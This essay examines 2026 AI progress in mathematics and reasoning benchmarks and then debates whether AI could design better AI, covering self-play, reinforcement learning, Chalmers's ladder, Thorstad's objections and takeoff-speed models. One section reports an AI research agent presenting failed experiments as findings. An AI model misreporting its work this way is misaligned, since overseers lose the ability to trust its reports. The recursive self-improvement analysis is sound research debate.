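FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems that mathematicians wrote for Epoch AI, a research institute. When it appeared in July 2025, the best AI system solved about 5 per cent. In September 2026 the technology site QbitAI reported, in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected set of 43 problems. Astra later solved the only problem that no AI had yet solved. The problems come from so many fields that probably no one person could solve them all. But the score does not show that Astra can do mathematics that people cannot, because the mathematicians who wrote the problems already knew the answers.

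Unsolved problems are a harder test. The mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a catalogue of more than 1,200 questions that Paul Erdős posed, and over half of them are still open. Many are open only because few people have tried them, so Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) uses 68 that Bloom chose for being important and difficult. Each system gets one attempt at each problem, with $300 of computing and 72 hours, and must write its proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step.

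Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems, and four other leading models solved none. One of Astra's solutions was a counterexample, which took 15 hours and cost $218. With bigger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra solved 5 at least once, for more than $220,000 in all. Proofs must be written in Lean, which makes the test harder than ordinary mathematics because a proof cannot cite a known theorem that nobody has yet written in Lean. An earlier AI solution to an Erdős problem took 18 pages as an ordinary paper and 1.2 million lines in Lean.

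By 29 October, the number of problems that anyone had solved had risen to 17, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from a collection that OpenAI published on 6 October, containing 722 manuscripts that an unreleased model had produced on 372 open problems. By comparison, von Neumann published about 150 papers in his life. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, an average result took about as much computing as three hours of its ChatGPT Pro service.

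OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and claims at least some progress on 372 of them, or about 9 per cent. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that the company counts 63 per cent of the 372 as fully solved, which would be about 6 per cent of the problems it tried. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer consider at least three of the results worthy of a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics.

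One of the most striking results concerns the zeros of the Riemann zeta function that determine how regularly the prime numbers are spread out. The Riemann hypothesis says that these zeros all have a real part of exactly 1/2. Nobody had been able to rule out zeros with real parts arbitrarily close to 1, and the model's proof rules out any above 7/8. The number of primes below x can therefore differ from the predicted number by at most roughly x^(7/8). For x = 10^16, that limit is about 10^14, while the Riemann hypothesis would lower it to about 10^8. Leech and colleagues quote the number theorist Frank Calegari, who said nobody had imagined that anyone could prove this without also proving the Riemann hypothesis.

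Multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers by the school method takes about n^3 steps, and no method can take fewer than about n^2. Mathematicians had reduced the exponent to 2.376 by 1987, and 37 more years of work brought it to 2.371. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a list of the release's results in computer science and related fields, includes a claimed proof that an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25, is enough. If the proof is right, the model closed about a third of the gap between 2.371 and 2 with a single result.

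### How much of it is right

About 42 per cent of the main results have Lean proofs. Lean guarantees that the steps of a proof are valid, but someone still has to confirm that the Lean statement matches the original problem. Leech and colleagues wrote four days after the release that they knew of no one who had done this for the collection. They were least worried about the zeta result, because its Lean statement is only nine lines long and uses a standard definition, and an outsider had repeated the check.

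Errors turned up quickly in some of the others. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI withdrew three papers the day after publication because of a wrong sign in one of them, and revised fourteen more. In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expected most of the results to be correct or fixable but thought some of the proofs without Lean versions would contain errors, possibly serious ones.

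Some of the papers are also very hard to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician says a senior colleague looked up the solution to one of his favourite problems and could not follow it. He said that as a journal editor he would have thrown it away.

The largest claims are the least settled. In September OpenAI announced a solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion and carries a $1 million prize. Two mathematicians working on the problem alleged the company had used their data and ideas, which OpenAI denies. A Cambridge team then found that the proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, does not match the paper. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, the team's leader, Anders Hansen, believes the Lean version solves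 the problem, but by a different argument.

On 26 October OpenAI announced three more results, including a proof of the Kakeya conjecture in any number of dimensions. The conjecture concerns rotating a needle in as little space as possible. OpenAI also said its models had shown that Yang–Mills theory, a framework used in particle physics, is mathematically sound. It has withheld that 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists examines it.

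The third was a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis is that every method for solving a standard logic puzzle takes time that grows exponentially with the number of unknowns, at some minimum rate. Dir.bg's *OpenAI твърди, че AI модели са решили трудни задачи в математиката* (2026) names three specialists who will lead the check. If the disproof is correct, it weakens the argument that better thinkers gain little on problems that double in difficulty. With some methods, the difficulty would double only with every hundred extra unknowns, or every thousand, although these methods might be too slow to use in practice.

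Even if a third of the unchecked results turned out to be wrong, the model would have solved far more open problems in a few weeks than any mathematician solves in a career. This seems to settle that a single system can do far more mathematics than a person can. It is less clear whether the model also has better ideas than the best mathematicians. Some of its advantage must come from being able to concentrate on 4,000 problems at once, which no group of specialists could do.

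According to Scientific American, the key step in one of Astra's results, on a well-known question in group theory, combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. The magazine attributes the success to superhuman patience in fitting pieces together rather than a great intellectual leap. Leech and colleagues note that even the zeta paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. By contrast, Quanta Magazine describes an earlier AI solution to an Erdős problem that drew on a branch of mathematics nobody had successfully applied to the problem. Within days, related techniques led to solutions of other important problems.

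Human mathematicians also mostly combine known methods, and von Neumann did it faster than anyone. The machines already look superhuman by his standard. It may take years to see whether they also meet Grothendieck's standard of introducing important new concepts, because that depends on later mathematicians adopting them.

### Where machines still fall short

Almost anyone can learn an unfamiliar game. ARC-AGI-3, a successor to Chollet's grid puzzles, is a set of small video games without instructions, so the player has to work out both the rules and the aim. People can solve all of them. When the test came out in March 2026, the best AI system scored about 0.5 per cent.

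The ARC Prize Foundation reported two scores for Astra in September, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Astra scored 62.7 per cent in the standard set-up, which is the same for every company's models. It scored 99.9 per cent in a set-up with tools that OpenAI had designed to manage what the model keeps in view during a long game.

The lower score is the fairer comparison with other models, and the higher one is better evidence of what Astra can do with help. The difference suggests that Astra can work out the games but is bad at keeping track of what it has learned, which people do without special tools. Neither score shows anything beyond the human range. But scores have risen from half a per cent in six months on a test meant to expose this weakness, which suggests that the weakness may not last.

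AI failed more clearly at open-ended research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished AI papers. The model had six days, $3,000 for its running costs, and extra money for experiments. The original researchers then reviewed the model's papers as conference submissions. They scored one 2 out of 6 and the other 1, and rejected both.

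The model did all the engineering without help. It read the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired broken machines, and its first ideas were much like the authors' own. But its judgement was poor. It dropped promising ideas after small, weak tests, then presented the failures as findings. Viet Nguyen, one of the authors, called its main inference "a huge leap". In one run the model planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on an approach after five. It reviewed its own drafts many times and never judged one good enough to accept, but it added caveats to its claims instead of starting again.

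Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that a machine had written them and may have preferred their own approach. The model was also weaker than Astra, though repeating one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave much the same result. Still, this is good evidence that speed can't replace judgement. Both runs ended with more than half of the $3,000 unspent, so a model a thousand times faster would probably have produced the same bad papers sooner, like the mediocre physicist Davis imagined speeding up.

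The contrast with mathematics may come from how easily someone can check the work. Lean can check whether a proof is correct, but no program can determine whether an experiment was worth doing. Kirgis and colleagues point out that the model's reviews of its own drafts raised many of the human experts' objections, so it could partly recognise bad research even though it could not produce good research. They warn that the reviews may be weak evidence of this ability, since a reviewer that rejects everything would also have been right about these two papers.

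### How wide the human range is

Yudkowsky argued in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008) that people imagine a scale of intelligence that runs from the village idiot to Einstein. He thinks the two are almost at the same point on a scale that includes mice, chimpanzees and every possible machine, because they have nearly identical brains. A machine moving up that scale would seem stupid for a long time, then pass Einstein soon after passing the village idiot.

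The second part does not follow from the first. The time it takes to cross a range depends on the speed of progress as well as the width, and progress might be slow within the human range. Suppose that range is only two steps wide, but each step takes ten times as much computing power as the last, so crossing it takes a hundredfold increase. That would take nearly seven years if the available computing power doubles every year, or two years if it grows tenfold every year. Machines that learn from human examples might also slow down near the top of the range, where few people can provide better ones.

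AI Impacts has collected dates for AI's progress across the human performance range on several tasks, including Go (*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, 2020) and sorting photographs by what they show (*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet*, 2020).

| Task | Range crossed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner to better than any human | About 49 years |
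| Go | Beginner to better than any human | More than 30 years |
| StarCraft, a strategy video game | Beginner to high professional level | About 20 years |
| Sorting photographs | Untrained person to trained person | 3 years |

Programs took decades to cross the human range in the three games. In chess, that range is about 2,080 rating points wide, and programs gained an average of 42 points a year while crossing it. They have gained about 770 more in the roughly two decades since, or nearly 40 a year. Their rate of improvement changed little after they passed the best human, which supports Yudkowsky's view that this level is not a special point on the scale. But the decades they took to reach it are evidence against the idea that machines cross the human range quickly.

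A defender of his picture could reply that a chess beginner and a champion differ mostly in training, while the village idiot and Einstein are supposed to differ in their brains. Someone with Carlsen's brain who had never played would still lose to a club player. This is a fair point about brains, but a machine has to acquire the training too, so the wider range may be the relevant one for predictions about machines.

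Recent crossings have been much faster. Leech and colleagues recall that AI systems struggled with primary-school word problems five years before the October release. In forecasting, *Tetlock Among the Machines* describes its author's view a year earlier that AI could not compete with the best people. Companies have spent far more on these systems than anyone spent on chess programs, so the shorter times may reflect greater effort rather than a narrower range. The crossing in mathematics is also incomplete, since 51 of Bloom's 68 problems were still unsolved at the end of October.

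The width of the human range also varies between tasks. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that persuaders of the same kind typically differed by only about 0.7 points, and even the gap between ordinary people and coached champions was only five. A machine that can out-persuade an average person therefore has little further to go before it can out-persuade anyone, much as Yudkowsky's picture suggests. In chess, at the average rate of progress, a program that had just overtaken a club player rated 1,500 was still 33 years from beating the world champion.

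## Whether building one takes a superintelligence first

If only a superintelligence could build a superintelligence, nobody could build the first one. Anyone who expects superintelligence must therefore believe that something less intelligent can produce it. That could be people (the direct route) or a series of increasingly intelligent machines (the stepwise route). Both routes fail if no mind can design one more intelligent than itself.

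### Whether a mind can design a better one

In *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter*, a 2021 essay for the *New Yorker*, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang examined the idea that programs could design better versions of themselves indefinitely. Olsen, in *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*, quotes him as finding the idea "less plausible" the more closely he looked at its assumptions. *Until Its Time Comes*, a reply that agrees with much of the essay, describes his alternative view that this kind of self-improvement happens in human civilisation as a whole, not in individuals.

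Chollet, too, treated civilisation as the real source of intelligence, and the history of technology fits this view. But civilisation would also build the AI. A society that has made machines stronger than any of its members could perhaps make one more intelligent than any of them without anyone first becoming more intelligent.

Yampolskiy's *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI* gives a more general argument, by contradiction. Suppose a program cannot solve some problem, but rewrites itself and then solves it. The rewriting was part of how the program solved the problem, so the program could solve it all along, which contradicts the assumption. Informally, anything that can produce a more intelligent agent is already as intelligent as that agent.

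The proof works only if being able to solve a problem includes being able to build something that solves it. By that definition, the engineers who built Deep Blue were better at chess than Kasparov, even though he would have beaten them easily in a game. They could in principle have done the program's calculations by hand, but Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second. A person spending a minute on each position would need nearly 70,000 years to get through what it examined in three minutes.

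Yampolskiy also cites a result by Matt Mahoney about chains of programs in which each writes the next. Anyone can describe the nth program by giving the first one and n, so the length of its shortest description grows no faster than the logarithm of n. A billion generations would add only about 30 bits. But description length is a poor measure of ability. Training can take a Go network from playing at random to beating every human while adding little to its description length. The trained network may contain tens of millions of numbers, but a much shorter description, consisting of the training program and the random choices made during training, is enough to reproduce it.

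### Von Neumann's own answer

Von Neumann asked a version of this question in lectures at the University of Illinois in December 1949. *Modelling Early Transitions Toward Autonomous Protocells* (2016) quotes him asking whether the building of automata by automata can "progress from simpler types to increasingly complicated types." He called a machine more complicated if it could do more difficult things, not if it was more intricate.

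Von Neumann noticed that "yes" and "no" both seem like obvious answers to whether something can produce a thing more complicated than itself. A machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes, and a machine that builds another must apparently contain a full description of it, plus instructions for building it. This suggests that each generation should be simpler than the last. But living things have descended from much simpler ones.

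He solved this by separating the machine from its description. The machine has a constructor, which reads a description and builds whatever it describes from loose parts, and a copier, which duplicates descriptions without interpreting them. Given a description of the whole machine, the constructor builds a second machine, and the copier supplies it with a copy of the description. If someone adds an extra device to the description, the new machine will have that device, making it more complicated than its parent, and its descendants will have the device too.

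Von Neumann wanted to know what a machine needs for its descendants to evolve, not just to copy itself. The lecture notes *Von Neumann and Natural Selection* point out that he knew crystals can copy themselves without ever growing more complex. He concluded that there is a critical size below which machines can build only simpler machines. Above it, the process can become "explosive", with each machine producing more capable ones. He guessed that the threshold lay in the millions of parts, but warned that the idea would remain vague until someone defined complication properly.

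Von Neumann's machine is a counterexample to the rule that a maker must be more complicated than what it makes. It does not show that people can design a better mind, because the machine only builds from a description it is given, and someone or something still has to find a description of a better mind.

Natural selection has found at least one such description without any intelligence. Random mutations altered the genes of apes, and the mutations that helped apes reproduce became more common. This one example refutes the claim that only a greater mind can produce a lesser one, but it is weaker evidence that the task is easy. In his 2012 reply to critics, Chalmers discusses Shulman and Bostrom's objection that even if intelligence evolved on only one planet in a trillion, anyone asking about the odds would live on such a planet, so our own existence is little evidence of what the odds are.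 Octopuses are better evidence, because their intelligence evolved separately from ours and we would be here to ask the question whether or not they were intelligent.

### How self-play goes past its teachers

Engineers can use trial and error too, and they do not have to wait for generations to be born. The clearest case of a program passing its makers in this way is DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero. At its centre is a neural network that looks at a Go position and gives two results: a probability for each possible move, which is its policy, and an estimate of who will win. Training goes like this:

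1. The network starts with random settings, so its first moves are nonsense.
2. Before each move, the program searches ahead. It follows many possible continuations, mostly those that the network favours, and uses the network's estimates to judge where they lead.
3. The search produces new probabilities for the moves. These are usually better than the network's first guess, because the search has looked at some of the consequences.
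4. The program plays whole games against itself in this way, and the rules decide who won.
5. Training adjusts the network so that its first guesses come closer to the results of the search, and its estimates closer to who actually won.
6. The better network now guides a better search, and the cycle repeats.

Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 60 per cent and move B 10 per cent. The search finds that A loses a group of stones eight moves later, and ends up with 5 per cent for A and 80 per cent for B. After enough training on such cases, the network gives A a low probability before any search. The search no longer has to examine that mistake and can look for problems further ahead. The chess network mentioned earlier learned from Stockfish's evaluations and plays at grandmaster level without looking ahead, which shows how much of a search one network can absorb.

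People who train a program through self-play don't have to play the game well. They supply the rules and the training method, and the program learns from the results of its games instead of a teacher's corrections, so a teacher's skill doesn't limit how good it can become. AlphaGo Zero won 100 games out of 100 against an earlier version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. Its successor, AlphaZero, used the same approach to become superhuman at Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi, each within 24 hours.

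Magnus Vinding, who questions the idea of an intelligence explosion in his book excerpt *When Machines Improve Machines*, warns against reading too much into those 24 hours, because they came after decades of work on hardware and years of work on the algorithm. He is right that the figure is weak evidence of how fast innovation can go. But what matters for the direct route is that the people who did that work were not superhuman at Go.

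Self-play depends on conditions that most work lacks. The program needs an exact model of its world, so that it can play millions of games using little compute for each, and a rule that determines who won.

### Rewards for answers that a program can check

Mathematics and programming come closest to meeting those conditions. *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes the usual method for language models. The model writes out its reasoning and marks its final answer. A program gives a reward of 1 if the answer matches the correct one and 0 otherwise. Training then makes the reasoning that led to rewards more likely. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists other automatic checks, including whether code passes its tests and whether a proof is valid.

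In a common version, the model attempts each problem many times, and training compares each attempt's reward with the average. With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the average is 0.25 if 4 attempts out of 16 succeed. The successful attempts are 0.75 above it and the failures 0.25 below, so the model shifts towards what the successful ones did. If all 16 fail, every attempt is average and the model learns nothing from that problem.

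Models therefore learn least from the hardest problems. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) gives this as the reason the standard method has trouble pushing a model past its starting limits. Self-play largely avoids the difficulty, because the opponent is always about as strong as the learner and one of them has to win. A curriculum tries to recreate this in mathematics by starting with problems the model sometimes solves and moving to harder ones as it improves.

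Checking an answer does not require the ability to find it. Lean can verify a proof that no human has thought of, so in principle a model can keep learning after it has surpassed every mathematician. OpenAI's October results are evidence that a model can go beyond what people had already worked out, though they do not show which part of its training made the difference.

### What human writing alone can teach

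Training a model only to predict human writing does less to push its abilities far beyond people's, because it rewards the model for giving the next words a person would have written, mistakes included. If a third of the people who write about a puzzle get it wrong, the best possible predictor will give wrong answers about a third of the time.

A model trained on human writing can still do somewhat better than the individual writers. If 101 people each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 60 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time. A model that always gave the most common answer would therefore beat every one of them. In 2024 Edwin Zhang and colleagues found a similar effect in chess, where a model trained on games by players rated up to 1,000 could play at about 1,500. But a majority vote corrects only mistakes that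 differ from person to person, and a model trained on games by players rated up to 1,500 did not clearly surpass them.

Predicting text can also be harder than writing it. Yudkowsky's example is a web page that lists products of two primes, each followed by the primes. The author only had to multiply, but predicting the primes from their product requires factorising it. Records of experiments are similar, since the experimenter copied down a result that a predictor would have to work out. So training on human text does not strictly limit a model to human ability. But most text is not like this, and only a small part of the training signal may reward ability above the human level.

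The difficulty is greatest where answers are hard to check, as in choosing research questions or planning a peace. For such tasks, companies often train models on people's choices between answers. This teaches a model to produce what the judges like, which is useful as long as they can tell good work from bad. When the work is beyond their own level, they may reward whatever looks impressive. The direct route has the least evidence behind it for work that is hard to check, such as the AI research papers that human reviewers rejected.

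### New abilities or old ones brought out

Researchers also disagree about whether training on checkable answers gives a model new abilities at all. They often study this with a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose training raises a model's success rate on some problem from 2 per cent to 50 per cent. With one attempt, the trained model is 25 times as likely to succeed. But given 256 attempts, the original model has a 99.4 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Training has made the model much more likely to find a solution it could already find with enough attempts.

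Yang Yue and colleagues found this pattern in several models in 2025. After training, the models did better on the first try, but with enough attempts the original models caught up and sometimes solved more problems. Training had apparently made the models more consistent but less varied. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) notes that habits such as checking one's work and backing out of a dead end exist in models before this training. The paper tests rival explanations by intervening in a model while it works on hard competition problems, and its subtitle attributes the gain to "a few decisions the base model would not make".

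Other researchers do find that trained models reach solutions the original model could not. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) proposes that training improves the small steps, which makes long chains of them possible. Suppose a proof needs 20 steps and a model gets each one right half the time. It will complete the proof about once in a million attempts. If training on easier problems raises the success rate for each step to 95 per cent, it will succeed more than a third of the time.

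Whether this counts as a new ability is partly a matter of definition, since the original model could have found the proof by luck. By that standard, self-play teaches a chess program nothing either, because a program picking at random among 30 legal moves would eventually play a perfect game. It would play any particular sequence of 40 moves about once in 10^59 tries. For practical purposes, a solution that would take longer than the age of the universe to find is a new one. The results of Yue and colleagues still suggest that training as people did it in 2025 mostly sharpened what models had already learned from human text, so the direct route may need better methods, or much more training, to go far beyond that.

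### Chalmers's ladder

If people cannot get all the way by themselves, they may need to get only slightly past their own level. Chalmers made this argument in 2010. He uses AI for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, AI+ for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ for one at least as far beyond that human as that human is beyond a mouse. AI+ is close to a super-von-Neumann, and AI++ is a superintelligence. His argument runs:

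1. There will be AI within centuries.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ within decades.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ within decades.
4. So there will be AI++.

Each premise assumes that no disaster prevents the work and that neither people nor machines lose interest or choose to stop. Chalmers supports the first premise by arguing that brains could be emulated and that evolution produced intelligence. His support for the second is that human-level AI could be built by a method that people can extend. For instance, if a learning program reaches the human level, its designers can probably give it more computing power or a somewhat better design.

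The argument depends mostly on its third premise, which rests on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis. This thesis holds that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. A machine 10 per cent more intelligent than its makers would then be at least 10 per cent better at design, and could make a successor at least 10 per cent more intelligent than itself. Forty-nine such steps would multiply intelligence by more than a hundred, although no one has a unit for measuring it this way. If each gain were only half as large as the last, intelligence would level off about 21 per cent above its starting point.

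The AI researcher Drew McDermott raised this possibility of shrinking gains in response to Chalmers. Chalmers replied that his definitions require every step to exceed a fixed minimum. That answers the formal point, but not McDermott's question of whether machines can keep taking steps of that size.

### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that the evidence for the proportionality thesis is very thin. He points out that Chalmers defends it with a single comparison: Turing differed only a little from an average person in his capacity for design, yet he designed a computer and the average person designed nothing of importance. Even if this is right, it describes one moment early in the history of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available. Intelligence also differs from the ability to design intelligent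 machines, since some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but could not have designed a computer.

Chalmers could restate his argument entirely in terms of design ability. He would then need a further reason to think that machines selected for skill at design would also become good at everything else. Thorstad adds that the restated comparison would fail anyway, because Turing's computers could not design anything.

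Thorstad argues that rapid growth is an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence, that a single step nobody can speed up would hold back the rest, and that hardware is running into physical limits. The best transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom. His most important objection is that ideas get harder to find because people find the easy ones first. A billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research led to more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s, but fewer than one by the 2000s. This difficulty comes from the problems themselves, so machine researchers would face it too.

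Thorstad cites a finding that research on computer chips became 18 times less productive between 1971 and 2014. Chip capacity still doubled about every two years because companies kept spending more on research. Falling productivity therefore makes each advance more expensive but does not necessarily prevent it. Thorstad's objections are mainly to explosive growth, so someone could accept them all and still expect slow progress to superintelligence.

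He also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose about 33 million times in fifty years, and nobody thinks computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, weather forecasting and other tasks, exponential growth in computing has brought only linear gains. But whether a gain is linear depends on the scale used to measure it. Every 400 rating points multiply the stronger chess player's odds by ten, so a steady gain in rating is an exponential gain in the odds of winning. Without an agreed unit for intelligence, the comparison does not show how hard the next step will be.

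### Whether a system can improve itself

Yampolskiy collects a different set of obstacles, to self-improvement itself. One is that a mind may be too complicated to understand itself. He calls this the Munchausen obstacle, after the baron who claimed to have pulled himself out of a swamp by his own hair. A squirrel cannot understand a squirrel's brain, and a more intelligent animal has a more complicated brain to understand. People have their own source code in their DNA and still do not know how it produces their intelligence.

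Designers can improve what they do not understand, as Chalmers replied to another critic, Igor Aleksander, who had claimed that building a greater intelligence requires complete self-knowledge. So even if understanding a mind always took a greater mind, people might not need more-than-human ability to start the process. Machine learning can reach results by a path that nobody planned, as AlphaGo Zero did without anyone working out how Go champions think.

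Yampolskiy also doubts that a system could test for intelligence above its own level. This is less of a problem for games and proofs, where results are easy to check, but it remains serious in areas where they are not. Faults too slight for tests to detect could also pass from version to version, like harmful mutations, and build up until they damaged the judgement that a system uses to choose its next changes.

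Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, found limits to how far current systems can improve themselves. When a language model repeatedly criticises and rewrites its own answers, the improvement levels off after a few rounds. Without outside feedback, its revisions often make its reasoning worse. Programs that rewrite parts of their own code depend on tests that people designed. When models train on the unfiltered output of earlier models, the range of their output narrows with each generation, a process known as model collapse.

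Zhang and colleagues borrow von Neumann's idea to suggest that self-improving AI may have a threshold as well. To cross it, a system would need an adequate description of itself and the ability to simulate and evaluate its own operation. They see only partial signs of this in current models.

They present this as a hypothesis about fully autonomous improvement, and it may be right about that. But building a series of increasingly capable machines does not require each one to improve without help. Evolution produced better brains for hundreds of millions of years in animals that could not describe their own brains, because natural selection tested the results. Self-play also shows that training on one's own output need not lead to collapse, since the rules of the game provide a test of good play. The stepwise route seems to need reliable outside tests more than a machine with perfect knowledge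 of itself.

### A workforce of copies

An intermediate view is that a great many machines of about von Neumann's ability would build the first superintelligence. People would build the first of these machines and then run as many copies as they could afford, so nothing more intelligent than the best humans would have to exist beforehand.

A developer that has trained a model could probably run many copies of it at once, because using a model takes much less computing than training it. Suppose a model learned from 30 trillion tokens in three months. As a rule of thumb, learning from a token takes about three times as much computing as writing one, so the same computers could write 90 trillion tokens in the next three months. A copy that writes 50 tokens a second would produce about 390 million in that time, so the computers could run about 230,000 copies. The real number would be lower, since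 chips are less efficient at writing text than at learning from it.

Whether this workforce is itself a superintelligence depends on the definition. Hundreds of thousands of von Neumanns working together could count as a collective superintelligence in Bostrom's sense. If they do, building a quality superintelligence might take a superintelligence first. But Ramez Naam, whom Vinding quotes, thinks collective superhuman intelligences already exist. His example is Intel, where large teams use computers to design the chips for their next computers. If Intel counts, then building a modern computer has always taken a superintelligence, and the question is much less interesting.

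Naam argues mainly that such a loop need not produce runaway growth. Intel, for example, grew more slowly as it got larger, even though its chips helped design their successors. Vinding adds that even a million times as many programmers would soon be waiting for hardware and energy. These are good reasons to expect delays, but the comparison with Intel is incomplete because its chips did not replace its engineers. In the imagined workforce, each round of work could produce more engineers, or better ones.

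A harder question is whether many people can replace one better mind. Kasparov's win against a crowd of thousands suggests that they sometimes cannot. If building a superintelligence required an idea that nobody of von Neumann's ability could have, a million copies of him would not have it either, but they might not need it. AlphaZero's designers devised a method that found ideas about Go they had never had themselves. The copies would have to invent a training method of that kind for general intelligence. People on the direct route are already trying to do this with fewer researchers.

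### What would tell the routes apart

On the direct route, a method devised by people would keep working well above the human level. Engineers could test this by giving such a system more computing power and harder problems without changing its design. If it kept improving far past the best people in most kinds of work, as AlphaZero did in three games, no intermediate designer would be needed. The stepwise route would be more likely if the system levelled off near the best humans and improved further only after AI systems had changed its design in ways people had not thought of. To tell the two apart, companies would need to record which ideas came from people and which from machines.

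Researchers could also test Chalmers's proportionality thesis directly by giving each new generation of models the same design job, such as finding a better way to train a small model, with the same tools and amount of computing. If more able models produced correspondingly better designs, the thesis would hold over that range. If models of very different ability produced about the same improvement, that would suggest that the easy ideas were running out, as Thorstad expects.

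Researchers could test whether a large number of less capable minds can replace a more capable one by comparing a thousand copies of an older model with a few copies of a newer one, at equal cost. If enough older copies could always match the newer ones, a large workforce could build a superintelligence without a smarter mind to help. Some of the design work would need a smarter mind if the older copies kept failing however many were added.

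## What each answer implies for the speed of takeoff

How long AI would take to get from human level to superintelligence depends on how high the upper limit on intelligence is and on whether humans or AI design the later systems. If AI designs them, it also depends on whether each generation produces its successor faster or more slowly than the one before.

| Case | What takeoff looks like | Likely length |
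|---|---|---|
| Low upper limit | AI passes the best people at most tasks and levels off slightly above them. Later gains come from speed and from running more copies. | Progress stops short of quality superintelligence |
| High limit, direct route | AI keeps improving as people add computing power and better methods. Nothing special happens at the human level. | Years or decades, or a single training run if one method covers the whole distance |
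| High limit, stepwise route, growing returns | Each generation arrives sooner than the last, until physics or a shortage of computers slows progress down. | Months to a few years |
| High limit, stepwise route, shrinking returns | Progress jumps when AI takes over the research, then each generation takes longer. | Decades, unless spending on research keeps rising |

Takeoff could still be eventful under a low limit, because people could run the best available mind very fast and in millions of copies. Takeoff by the direct route could also be sudden. Chess programs took decades to overtake people, but AlphaZero went from random play to superhuman play within a day. If people found a training method that worked as well for thinking in general, one training run could produce a mind far above the human range before any AI had designed anything.

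### Effort against resistance

In Bostrom's formula, the speed of takeoff is optimisation power, or effort, divided by recalcitrance, or resistance to improvement. At first people supply almost all the effort. Bostrom expects a "crossover", after which the system itself supplies most of it. If effort then grows in proportion to intelligence, the speed of takeoff depends on recalcitrance:

- If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially, and every doubling takes the same time.
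- If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, the two cancel out. The system gains the same amount each year, so each doubling takes twice as long as the last.
- If recalcitrance halves whenever intelligence doubles, each doubling takes half as long as the last.

These cases treat intelligence as a quantity with a unit, but it has none. The formula is also hard to test, because recalcitrance can be measured only by seeing how much improvement a given effort brings. Still, under the formula, rising difficulty does not rule out a fast takeoff, since effort may rise faster.

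In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky put the question in terms of investment. If a mind uses its thinking to improve its own thinking, how much better does it get, and how much further improvement does that make possible? In his 2008 chapter on AI risk, he had compared this to a nuclear chain reaction, where k is the average number of further fissions each fission causes. When physicists started the first reactor in Chicago in 1942, k was 1.0006, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. If k had been slightly below 1, the reaction would have died out.

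If each improvement in an AI leads to another 0.9 times as large, the total gain levels off at ten times the first improvement. If each leads to another 1.01 times as large, the total grows without limit. Over the first few improvements, an observer would have trouble telling a ratio of 0.99 from one of 1.01.

Yudkowsky thinks human evolution is evidence for high returns. Apes could not redesign their own brains, so he argues that the effort behind each improvement came from natural selection and stayed roughly constant. Brains kept improving for millions of years with no obvious slowdown. But selection may have grown stronger as apes had to compete with cleverer rivals, in which case returns could have been falling all along. The falling productivity of drug and chip research, which Thorstad cites, is evidence against high returns.

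### How long a series of doublings takes

Economists have a simple model of the stepwise route. It depends on the returns to research, r, which is how many times AI software doubles in efficiency for each doubling of cumulative research effort. When efficiency doubles, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers of a given ability. Suppose that AI does all the research and the number of computers stays fixed:

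1. To double efficiency, cumulative effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before.
2. Each doubling also gives the project twice as many researchers, who get through the work twice as fast.
3. So each doubling takes 2^(1/r) / 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the last.

At r = 1 the extra researchers exactly make up for the extra difficulty. At r = 1.5, each doubling takes 79 per cent as long as the last, and at r = 0.75 it takes 26 per cent longer. The table shows the total time if the first doubling takes six months.

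| Doublings | Gain in efficiency | r = 1.5 | r = 1 | r = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 64 times | 22 months | 36 months | 69 months |
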